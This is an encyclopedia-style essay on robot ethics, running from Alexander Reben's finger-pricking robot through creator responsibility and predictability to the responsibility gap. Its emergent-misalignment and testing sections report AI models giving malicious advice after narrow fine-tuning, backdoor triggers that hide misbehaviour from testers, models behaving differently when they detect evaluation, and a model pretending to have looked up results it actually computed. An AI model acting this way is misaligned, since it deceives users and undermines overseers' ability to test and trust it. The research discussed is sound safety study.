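# Robots whose decisions their creators cannot predict, and the ethics of building machines for harmful or contested tasks

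## A robot built to hurt people unpredictably

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should design, use and answer for machines that act in the physical world. Much of it concerns two questions. The first is who is responsible when a machine injures someone and its creator (whoever designed, trained or manufactured it) could not have foreseen the injury. The second is whether anyone may build a machine for a task that is harmful in itself, or that many people believe is wrong. Writers usually discuss the first in connection with self-driving cars and software that learns, and the second in connection with weapons. A small robot from 2016 raises both questions and is simple enough to show where they differ.

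Alexander Reben, an artist and roboticist in Berkeley, California, built the robot and called it The First Law. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), in which the first of three fictional laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Reben's robot is designed to injure people, though very slightly. It is a metal arm with a needle at the tip that sometimes swings down and pricks a finger placed beneath it. Kleinman (2016), in *'Harmful' robot aims to spark AI debate*, reported that Reben had programmed the machine so that it would not prick every finger it could. Reben told the BBC, "I don't know who it will or will not hurt."

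### Land mines, drones and a blender

Ben Guarino interviewed Reben for the Washington Post. His article, syndicated as NDTV's *This robot chose to injure the man who built it*, describes an arm on a base no larger than a sheet of printer paper. Reben had used the arm before in an automatic head-scratcher, with a wire brush at the tip. When a sensor like a laptop's track pad detects a finger, the software runs, and the arm either comes down hard enough to make a small hole in the skin or leaves the finger alone. The needles are the replaceable kind that people with diabetes use, according to CIO New Zealand. Reben told the BBC that the machine cost about $200 and took a few days to put together, and that he had no plans to exhibit or sell it.

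The robot may not make a single yes-or-no decision about each person. A reporter who tried it for KPBS's *A Robot That Harms*, an NPR story from August 2016, watched the arm swing past several times before it pricked. If each pass is a separate trial, anyone who waits long enough will almost certainly bleed, and only the timing is unpredictable.

Reben built a real object because he thought people could too easily dismiss a thought experiment. He told Terdiman, in the Fast Company interview *This robot intentionally hurts people and makes them bleed*, that "once something exists in the world, you have to confront it," a reason ScienceAlert repeats. He also deliberately kept the machine simple. He told Dormehl, for *An artist built a robot that stabs humans*, that interesting ethical problems can arise without advanced AI.

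In *The First Law*, the project's page on his website, Reben argues that the robot of the same name is new because it sometimes leaves a person unhurt and nobody can tell beforehand when. By his account, a land mine involves no decision because it always goes off when someone steps on it, and with a drone, a person decides to fire. He considers a radar-operated gun much the same as a land mine, since it shoots at whatever fits a description that its programmers wrote. Someone who sticks a hand into a running blender has made the decision personally, and the outcome is certain. He adds that people build weapons to kill when someone trips or fires them, whereas most people regard hurting someone for no purpose as morally wrong.

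The comparison implies two tests for a machine that decides to harm. No person may make the choice at the moment of harm, which rules out the drone and the blender, and the trigger must not determine the outcome, which rules out the mine and the gun. The second test is too easy to pass. A land mine with a corroded fuse that fires only occasionally would pass it, but nobody would say that the mine makes decisions. The radar-operated gun fails it, even though sorting targets by their features looks more like deciding than an occasional misfire does. The blender is also closer to the robot than Reben allows, because people choose to put their fingers under the robot's needle too, though they can't be certain of the result. And the maker of a land mine can say as truthfully as Reben that he does not know whom it will hurt. Reben's robot still differs from a working mine, because knowing that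 a finger is on its sensor isn't enough to predict whether it will hurt the person.

### "Unpredictable, but not random"

Accounts disagree about how the robot decides whether to prick someone. The NPR reporter in KPBS described its actions as unpredictable but not random, and quoted Reben as saying that he, its creator, cannot predict them. According to the Post interview in NDTV, the software uses no machine learning or artificial intelligence but is more complex than a 50:50 coin flip. When Guarino asked how likely a prick was, Reben answered, "I don't know the probability."

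Other journalists treated the robot as a simple game of chance. CIO New Zealand attributed the prick to a random algorithm. Futurism's headline was *Scientists Created a Robot that Randomly, and Intentionally, Hurts People*, although the article repeats that the odds are not 50:50. The technology blog Geeks Are Sexy (2016) concluded that if the robot acts randomly, the debate is less about whether someone may build a robot that decides to inflict pain than about whether a random action counts as a decision at all. Paul Ducklin went further in a reader comment under an article by the security company Sophos. He argued that a truly unpredictable outcome must be random, and is therefore not a decision in the sense that Reben intends.

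Ducklin's inference is premature, because Reben claims only that he himself cannot predict the outcome. A program can follow a fixed rule and still surprise its author if the rule depends on something he never measures, such as the exact millisecond at which the finger lands. But Reben's denials do not rule out chance either. A coin weighted to land heads 30 per cent of the time is still random, even though the odds are not 50:50. If the computer also chooses the weighting at random, the programmer will not know the probability. Neither interview gives the rule, so the program could be using a fixed rule or chance. Reben's statements do support the conclusion that the software does not learn, and that he can predict neither an individual prick nor its probability.

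*This robot chooses which human victims it wants to inflict pain on*, a WIRED UK story, is almost certainly mistaken in claiming that the robot holds back from pricking so that nobody will switch it off. Mental Floss' *Finger-Pricking Robot Was Designed to Inflict Pain* repeated the claim without support. The WIRED UK story also credited Reben with a research paper on learning agents and a red button for stopping them, but the words it attributed to him match the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about work by its associate Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. The mix-up probably arose because the BBC story discussed DeepMind's research on a "kill switch" alongside Reben's robot. To hold back for fear of being switched off, the robot would also need some way to link its pricks to the off switch, and the finger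 sensor and non-learning software that Reben described don't provide one.

### Behaviour and purpose

However the software works, the robot is open to two separate objections. Its creator cannot predict what it will do, and he built it to hurt people. Reben conflates these when he writes that the important questions come from the unpredictability. The two vary independently, as an example machine for each combination shows.

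| | Predictable once someone sets it off | Unpredictable even then |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable purpose** | A kitchen blender | A security robot in a shopping centre |
| **Harmful purpose** | A land mine | Reben's First Law |

The security robot is a real case. *Mall security bot knocks down toddler, breaks Asimov's first law of robotics* (Perlongo, 2016) reports on a robot guard at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. Its creators presumably neither wanted nor foresaw the collision, and hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to patrol a shopping centre, so the case raises the question of who is to blame rather than whether the task is permissible. A land mine's effect on the person who steps on it is predictable, but people disagree about whether anyone should make or lay one. "Harmful" in the table describes the task without settling whether it is ever justified, and armies that lay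 mines believe it is.

The categories in the table are not sharply separated. A blender can short-circuit, and a guard robot behaves as expected on most days. It is also not always possible to tell a machine's purpose from its parts. Reben told the BBC that the arm on his head-scratching robot has the same design as the arm that draws blood, and that converting one to the other took him only a few days.

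### Who answers for a machine

Assigning blame requires distinguishing a machine's creator from its operator, the person or body that puts it to use. The two are often different, as when a company creates a car and a driver operates it. Reben is both when he demonstrates his robot himself, but if a gallery borrowed it and invited visitors to try it, the gallery would be the operator.

Creators also differ in how much of a machine's behaviour they write. In a learning system, data or experience sets part of it. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees follows a written rule. An email filter learns from the messages that users mark as junk, so nobody at the email company wrote down everything it treats as suspicious. The First Law follows written rules, like the thermostat, if Reben's account of the software is right. Many newer robots are like the filter, because engineers have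 begun to run them with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. Researchers tested such models on everyday situations, such as helping someone in a kitchen, and found that every one approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. Unlike Reben's arm, those models were general tools not made to hurt people.

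A machine is autonomous if it can select and carry out actions without a human deciding each one. The driverless cars that the roboticist Rodney Brooks sees whenever he leaves home are autonomous, since they travel around the city with nobody inside. An autonomous machine need not have free will or be able to learn. A machine can also learn without being autonomous, such as a program that has learned to mark possible tumours on a scan but leaves every diagnosis to a doctor. The radar-operated gun is autonomous by this definition, although Reben denies that it decides anything.

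Reben bills his robot as the first to break Asimov's law "autonomously and intentionally". The claim of autonomy is easy to accept, but it is hard to find anything in the machine that counts as intention. Reben was the one who intended to hurt someone, when he fixed a needle to the arm. Dormehl objected that the robot is not really breaking a rule that nobody has taught it. Ducklin, in the Sophos comments, said that Asimov's laws guide how people construct robots, and argued that a robot built without them has not departed from them of its own accord.

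"Responsible" has two senses here. Something is causally responsible for a harm if it helped to bring the harm about, as a storm does when it drops a branch on a parked car. Moral responsibility makes it fair to blame someone or to demand an apology or amends. Reben's robot is causally responsible for the bleeding, but it makes no sense to blame a machine like this. After trying it, the reporter for CIO New Zealand noted that one can yell at a person who inflicts pain, but yelling at a robot would do no good. The candidates for moral responsibility, if anyone bears it, are the creator, the operator and perhaps the volunteer who offered the finger.

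Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome. The control condition requires that the person could influence it. A passenger who falls against a stranger when the train lurches does not meet this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew the relevant facts or was in a position to know them. Suppose a host serves cake to a guest with a nut allergy, and the guest falls ill. The host is to blame if the label listed nuts and he did not read it, because he was in a position to know, but not if the bakery left the nuts off the label.

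Whether Reben meets these conditions depends on the outcome in question. It is doubtful that he meets them for a single prick of one finger, because he neither chooses whether the needle comes down that time nor knows whether it will. But he meets both for the existence of a machine that pricks some of the people who try it, since he designed it to do that and could have left the arm scratching heads. In the interview that NDTV carried, he said it was clear that he had programmed the robot and easy for people to hold him responsible. He was worried about harm from a system that many people and corporations had built together, where he could not see who would be accountable.

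Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, likewise held Reben ethically responsible for any harm the robot does, because he designed it. She told Fast Company, in remarks that TechWorm's *This robot can intentionally hurt people and make them bleed* reproduces, that the harm becomes less "intentional" the less people can anticipate a robot's behaviour. She suggested that it might make more sense to view increasingly autonomous machines as like animals, whose behaviour people cannot always anticipate either. The analogy excuses a creator less than it first appears to, because a dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing when it will, and Reben knew that his robot could hurt people before anyone put a finger under it.

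## What it means that a creator cannot predict a machine

Like the owner of a dog that bites, the creator of a machine that people call unpredictable may still foresee a good deal about it. Predicting a single act, such as whether the needle will come down on a particular visitor's finger, is different from predicting what kinds of things the machine may do, and perhaps how often. A creator can often do one and not the other, so a claim that nobody could have predicted a harm is hard to assess until the speaker makes clear whether it concerns the single act or the kind of act.

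### Fifty visitors and one needle

Suppose a robot like Reben's pricks each visitor with probability 0.2, regardless of what happened to earlier visitors, and 50 people try it. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because Reben says he does not know his robot's probability. The expected number of pricks is 50 × 0.2 = 10. The count varies between groups of 50, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. By the exact binomial distribution, it falls between 5 and 15 in 95 per cent of runs, and between 4 and 16 in 98 per cent. The chance that all 50 people leave unhurt is 0.8⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 70,000.

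None of this helps the creator predict which visitors the robot will hurt. There are more than ten billion ways to pick ten people out of 50, and each is equally likely. The best guess about any one visitor is that the needle will miss, which is right four times in five but never identifies anyone who will bleed. The creator could truthfully repeat Reben's remark that he doesn't know whom the robot will hurt, while being almost certain that it will hurt somebody.

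Not knowing the probability matters less than it seems, because anyone could estimate it by putting a dummy finger on the sensor 1,000 times and counting the pricks. If the true rate is near 0.2, the estimate would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of it. The estimate is a good guide to how often later visitors will be pricked only if the machine keeps behaving the same way, which depends on why it is unpredictable.

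### Chance, learning and unreadable weights

The simplest reason a creator cannot predict a machine is that the creator has built chance into it. The program draws a number and acts on the result. Ordinary software produces such numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and anyone who has both can work out every "random" choice in advance. *FlyAI* (2024), which describes a system that feeds a living fly's responses into a computer's decisions, notes that hackers have sometimes worked out how an AI system operates by finding its seed. The fly is meant to make the system harder to predict and therefore harder to exploit. That is a sensible reason to want chance in a security system, but it does not reassure a person whom a robot might prick with a needle. Even when creators cannot predict which act a machine will choose, they know what kinds of act are possible because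 they wrote the list of options.

Learning that continues in use is different because the machine's rule changes. Two copies of an email filter may be identical when installed. A year later, after their owners have marked different messages as junk, one copy blocks a newsletter that the other lets through. The company that wrote the filter could have foreseen that the copies would diverge, but to predict what either would do with the newsletter, it would have needed to know every message that copy's owner had marked as junk.

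*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) examines the best-known mathematical guarantee that a learning machine will end up close to the behaviour its creator wanted. The guarantee comes from the theory of probably approximately correct learning. Given enough randomly drawn examples, a learner that meets the theory's conditions will, with high probability, have a low error rate. The conditions are demanding, because the examples must come from one fixed distribution and be correctly labelled, and the rules the learner can consider must include one close to the right answer. That last condition is difficult to check for a task like recognising tigers in photographs, because nobody can write down the right answer as a formula. Some classes of rule that are easy to state are provably impossible to learn in this sense.

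Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee limits how often the machine errs, but not how badly. A household robot could satisfy it by recognising a cup 999 times in 1,000, even if it poured boiling water over somebody's hand the other time. In practice engineers usually rely on a weaker check, which is to test the machine on examples held back from training. Marino and Tamburrini point out that a machine can do well on both the training and test examples and still do badly elsewhere if neither set was representative, and that assuming they were is as hard to justify as any inference from past cases to future ones. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that because of such limits nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does.

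Creators may also be unable to predict a machine that stopped learning before it left the laboratory. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large language model has billions. Engineers do not choose the weights themselves. They use a training program that gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The creator can print out all the weights afterwards but will not find a rule against giving advice on poisoning people, because the network does not store its behaviour as a list of rules.

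With a network like this, the difficulty is the reverse of the one Reben describes. If the creator switches off any built-in randomness, they can easily predict a single act by running a copy of the network on the same input. It is much harder to find out what the network would do with all the inputs nobody has tried, and therefore what kinds of acts it is capable of.

The number of untried inputs depends on where people use the machine. A lift controller receives a few dozen button presses in different orders. A chatbot can receive any text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 to the power of 80 strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more meaningful ones than anyone could test. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code.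 It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) that the creator of a large general-purpose model has "only seen a fraction of possible uses". She added that if people can go on training a model after its release, nothing stops them from undoing much of the work that made it safe.

Even a very simple machine can surprise its creator in an open environment. The creators of the guard robot at the Stanford Shopping Center could have understood every line of its code without knowing that a toddler would be in its way that afternoon, though they could have known that toddlers visit shopping centres.

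### Rice's theorem

Some writers trace the unpredictability of machines to logic, usually citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice showed that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

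Suppose a perfect checker could determine, for any program controlling a robot arm with a needle, whether the arm would ever lower the needle. Someone could then take any other program and build a robot that runs it with the arm disconnected, and that reconnects the arm and pricks someone if the program finishes. Because this robot lowers the needle exactly when the program finishes, the checker could determine, for any program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

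The theorem is about a procedure that works for every program, but people often cite it as if it covered each program separately. A program that only keeps the arm still, for example, will clearly never prick anybody. Engineers can also write a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, which is tolerable if creators are willing to write theirs in a form it can approve.

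Rice's theorem therefore does little to excuse an individual creator. Reben had to understand only one program, not all possible programs, and he decided what it would be. The theorem doesn't explain much about neural networks either. A network that performs a fixed number of steps on inputs of limited length always finishes, so in principle someone could run it on every input and inspect the results. In practice there are far too many inputs, though better methods might reduce the computation needed.

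### Machines that outplay their creators

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was unpredictable because of its skill. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov. If they could have worked out in their heads what it would play, they could have beaten him themselves. They could predict that it would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would succeed as it improved.

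Skill therefore makes a system's individual actions harder to predict but its results easier to predict. A die roll does not become more predictable by being part of a longer plan. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the same observation about Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go. It also quotes the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, which some researchers use when people become less sure of a system's exact actions and surer of where those actions will lead.

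Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted a stronger result. He claimed to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its goals, even if its goals are known. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
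2. Someone who can predict those decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

Step 2 fails for anyone with a second computer. A person who knows nothing about chess could run a copy of Deep Blue, let it finish calculating, and announce its move before the original plays it. The copy is arguably doing the predicting, and Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's thesis that the quickest way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. But a creator who wants to know whether a machine is about to do something terrible has no reason to care whether the warning comes from a person or a copy. A more serious limit is that the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and in an open environment nobody has those in advance.

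Step 3 is also doubtful. If a person took a month to reach a decision that the machine reached in a second, most people would not call the two equally smart.

Even if every step of the proof were sound, the contradiction would arise only for someone who could predict all the decisions. A club player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being as good as a grandmaster. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* has a subtitle that limits the claim to the impossibility of predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than guessing. So at most the proof shows that an unaided human could not predict some individual actions of a superintelligence. It doesn't show which ones, or whether any of them would be harmful.

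Much of his paper collects reasons to think that people could predict the kinds of action a machine would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that competing superintelligent agents would follow economic rationality in some respects, and that whoever shaped a system's values could infer a lot about the world it would bring about. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata whose details can only be worked out by running every step become predictable when described in less detail.

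The best opposing argument doesn't depend on the proof. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called a system strongly "uncontainable" if it can use facts that people don't know to win in ways they would not recognise beforehand as winning. A tenth-century commander listing every way a castle could fall would have left out aircraft, however careful he was. In a case like this, the creator cannot predict even the kind of act the machine will choose. The machine need not be a superintelligence, since a system that is less capable overall may search among options that people seldom consider.

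To make a machine safe, its creator has to exclude certain kinds of act but doesn't have to predict which of the others it will choose. Programmers can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move, by having it check each move against the rules before playing it, even though they don't know which legal move it will play. The unpredictability of single acts therefore doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The rules of chess give programmers a complete list of what to exclude. Nobody has such a list for a machine that can send emails, write programs and talk to strangers, so his conclusion is probably right for these machines, even though his proof doesn't support it.

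### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the non-profit group Truthful AI, with several colleagues, published an experiment in which language models showed a kind of behaviour that surprised their creators. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and receives code that has a security flaw but is not marked as insecure. They used these examples to fine-tune several models, including GPT-4o, which ran most versions of ChatGPT at the time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of data.

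The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but its answers to questions unrelated to programming had also changed. One answer was that AI should enslave humans. Another, to a researcher posing as someone fed up with her husband, recommended muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding". The team looked further only because the model gave itself 40 out of 100 when asked to rate its own alignment, which is roughly how well its aims match human values. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

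Quanta Magazine reports that the model gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, while the lower figure comes from 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is therefore fairer to quote.

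Comparisons with other training data suggest that the insecure code alone was not enough to produce the change. The blog post on emergent misalignment, which reproduces the paper's abstract, reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model's other answers were then malicious only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about it would have found nothing wrong.

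#### Whether experts saw it coming

Evans anticipated that people would say they had expected the result, so before releasing the paper, his team gave researchers a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. In the thread that *on emergent misalignment* quotes, he reports that they found the real results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Many people did say after publication that they had expected the result, but the survey deserves more weight because its respondents did not know how the experiment had come out.

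Colin Fraser, one of the people who claimed to have foreseen it, added that he was surprised anyway. He had predicted, correctly, that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. His case shows that whether a kind of act is predictable depends greatly on how specifically it is described. Specialists apparently could not foresee that the model would suggest poisoning a husband, though a thoughtful observer in 2024 could foresee that something else would go wrong.

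#### What the follow-ups found

Other groups soon produced the effect with other data. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40 per cent of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, based on eight answers to each of 168 questions outside those subjects. Evans said in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and persisted in models that reason at length before answering.

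The effect is less universal than these numbers suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 openly available models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It also appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping training early would have avoided it entirely while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour sensitive to trivial features of the data. For example, the lengths of the responses explained much of why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

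Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that a reported rate depends on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight models on eight forms of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. Someone who knows only that a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time therefore does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

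Researchers disagree about why training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour so broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. They found patterns they interpreted as "misaligned personas", including a toxic one that could be used to predict which models would show emergent misalignment. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

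Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and say that the effect can be predicted before fine-tuning begins. They ran each original model on the training data and on 822 ordinary questions, and measured how similar its internal activity on each question was to its activity on the training data. The more similar the activity, the more malicious the model's answers to that question tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

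This is good evidence that the effect follows a pattern, but the title overstates the result. The correlation can be used to rank questions by how badly a model will answer them if training makes it misaligned. It doesn't help a creator who has no idea that insecure code might have such an effect. Also, the researchers selected the 822 questions because a model could plausibly give an evil answer to them.

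Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the warning problem in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote over 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular set of data would noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception or flattery. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data did little or no better than chance. A purpose-built system, which combined an AI model's inspection of the data for corrupting patterns with how common each failure had been in earlier experiments, did much better. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, it would rate the first as the more likely to fail about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

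On a test with equal numbers of each outcome, it was still wrong about three times in ten, and the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions instead of real conversations. But whether a kind of act is predictable depends partly on the date, since a creator who fine-tunes a model in late 2026 can look for a danger that most specialists did not suspect two years earlier.

### From tests to use

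A creator who can't predict a machine's behaviour from its design can test it. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If the true probability of failure in each use is p, the chance of passing all 3,000 is (1 − p)^3,000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.001. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out one that high. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

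The calculation also assumes that use resembles the tests. The model with the hidden trigger could pass 3,000 tests and then misbehave frequently for the first customer who typed the trigger. Language models are also harder to test because they can often detect that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 20 models 32 scenarios about starting a war, ten times with a sentence about being evaluated and ten times without. The sentence changed the judgments of many of the models.

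The most direct evidence on how well tests predict a model's behaviour in use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. They took real conversations with an older model, deleted its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers compared these counts with the new model's behaviour after release.

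When misbehaviour involving forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 per cent of cases, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. One likely reason is that the method's simulated conversations were more realistic. Another copy of the model, asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, classified at least 98.9 per cent of the usual tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

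Predicting how often each misbehaviour would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, the newest ChatGPT model the researchers compared in this way, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better for rates that changed substantially, but nobody knows before release which those will be. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. The researchers knew about this behaviour from an earlier model and were looking for it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the gap to differences between their simulation and the real system, which they may be able to fix.

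Models that act through other software are harder to simulate, because the result of each step depends on files and websites that keep changing. Testing an unreleased model on real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, as happened in 2026 when AI agents attacked real organisations during evaluations. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the outside software, with promising results.

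Simulations are still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of containing it, but it would be expected to happen ten times over 100 million conversations with the released product.

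## The argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does

A company may know roughly how often its product will fail badly without knowing whom it will harm. Whether that ignorance excuses the company depends on how much a person must know, and be able to influence, to be responsible for a harm. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that when the product is a learning machine, neither its creator nor its operator can fairly be blamed. Philosophers use his title as the name for situations in which a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but nobody can fairly be blamed.

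Matthias started from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and whoever uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. Common knowledge can take the place of a manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that burned normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is responsible.

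Sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm even an ordinary machine causes. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician. Everyone regards it as an accident, and society bears the cost. Matthias thought that learning machines would cause more and more harms that fit neither the manual nor people's sense of justice.

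### The premises

Matthias did not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. A person who cannot predict what a machine will do does not have enough control over it.
3. The creators and operators of machines that learn in use cannot predict what those machines will do.
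4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. Some of the things these machines do will cause harm.
6. Therefore there will be harms for which it is not fair to hold anybody responsible.

"Control" in the first premise covers both the control condition and the knowledge condition. The fourth premise rules out the obvious way to avoid the problem, doing without the machines, but it does not help to show that any particular harm lacks a responsible person. Matthias gives planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis as examples of work that needs these machines.

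He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. That makes the conclusion sound broader than it is, because a court can order a company to pay for a harm without finding it at fault.

### From coder to "creator of software organisms"

Matthias supports the claim about prediction with a short history of programming, in which programmers give up more control at each stage. A coder writes every statement of a program and can read it at any time, so every error is the coder's own. The programmer of an expert system writes facts and rules, and a search routine combines them. The programmer may not know the order in which the routine will use the rules, but can still find a false one and correct it. A neural network contains no list of rules to check, so its creator can only give it test inputs and observe the outputs.

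In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and adjusts itself according to a score. Matthias is mainly interested in machines that do this while people are using them. They learn by trying things that may not work, so they inevitably make mistakes, which their creators have to permit. In genetic programming, a computer generates many programs, keeps those that do best at a task, recombines their parts and repeats the process until it has a working program that nobody wrote. Finally, an autonomous agent may act where its creator cannot see it, and the creator may hear of a fault only much later. By this stage, Matthias says, the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms".

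Some of these losses of control matter less than others. Distance hardly matters, since a person who posts a letter bomb is responsible for the explosion despite being far away when it goes off. Not having written the program matters more, but Matthias himself notes that the designer of a neural network still decides what its inputs and outputs mean. A network whose only outputs are commands to move lifts can learn to move them badly, but it cannot learn to take money from a bank account. A creator who gives a program access to email and the web gives up much more control over the kinds of things it may do, whichever method produced the program.

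### The stranded executive

Matthias's most useful example is a lift system. A tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts needs software that adapts to the people in the building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there, and they should stop waiting there when the conference ends. In the example, the system leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage.

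The manufacturer argues that the lift has changed its own settings since installation to suit the building's traffic, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented that particular half hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the software would eventually minimise overall waiting time, but not that it would serve every passenger well in the meantime. Matthias accepts this defence and concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for what the lift did.

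He accepts it too quickly, because overall waiting time can be low even when one person has a terrible wait. Suppose the software finds a new pattern that saves 1,000 passengers five seconds each but makes the executive wait an extra 30 minutes. The passengers save 5,000 seconds between them and the executive loses 1,800, so the total falls by 3,200 seconds and the software keeps the pattern. The manufacturer chose overall waiting time as the measure of improvement, and could have noticed that it permits very long waits on quiet floors.

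The manufacturer could also have added a fixed rule that sends the nearest working lift to any call older than five minutes. The rule would work whatever the software had learned, without anyone having to predict which floor would need it.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, point out that safeguards like this can stop a machine from finding a solution better than any its designers imagined. A health program that may never recommend exercise above a certain level cannot recommend more to a patient who would benefit. For the lift, the drawback is probably a slightly longer average wait. Where the drawback is serious, the creator may be right to leave out the safeguard, but is still responsible for that decision and can be asked to defend it.

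### Two footnotes

Matthias deals with two of the most important objections in footnotes. One is that creators can predict the behaviour of learning machines statistically. He replies that even knowing that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance would not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, so it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

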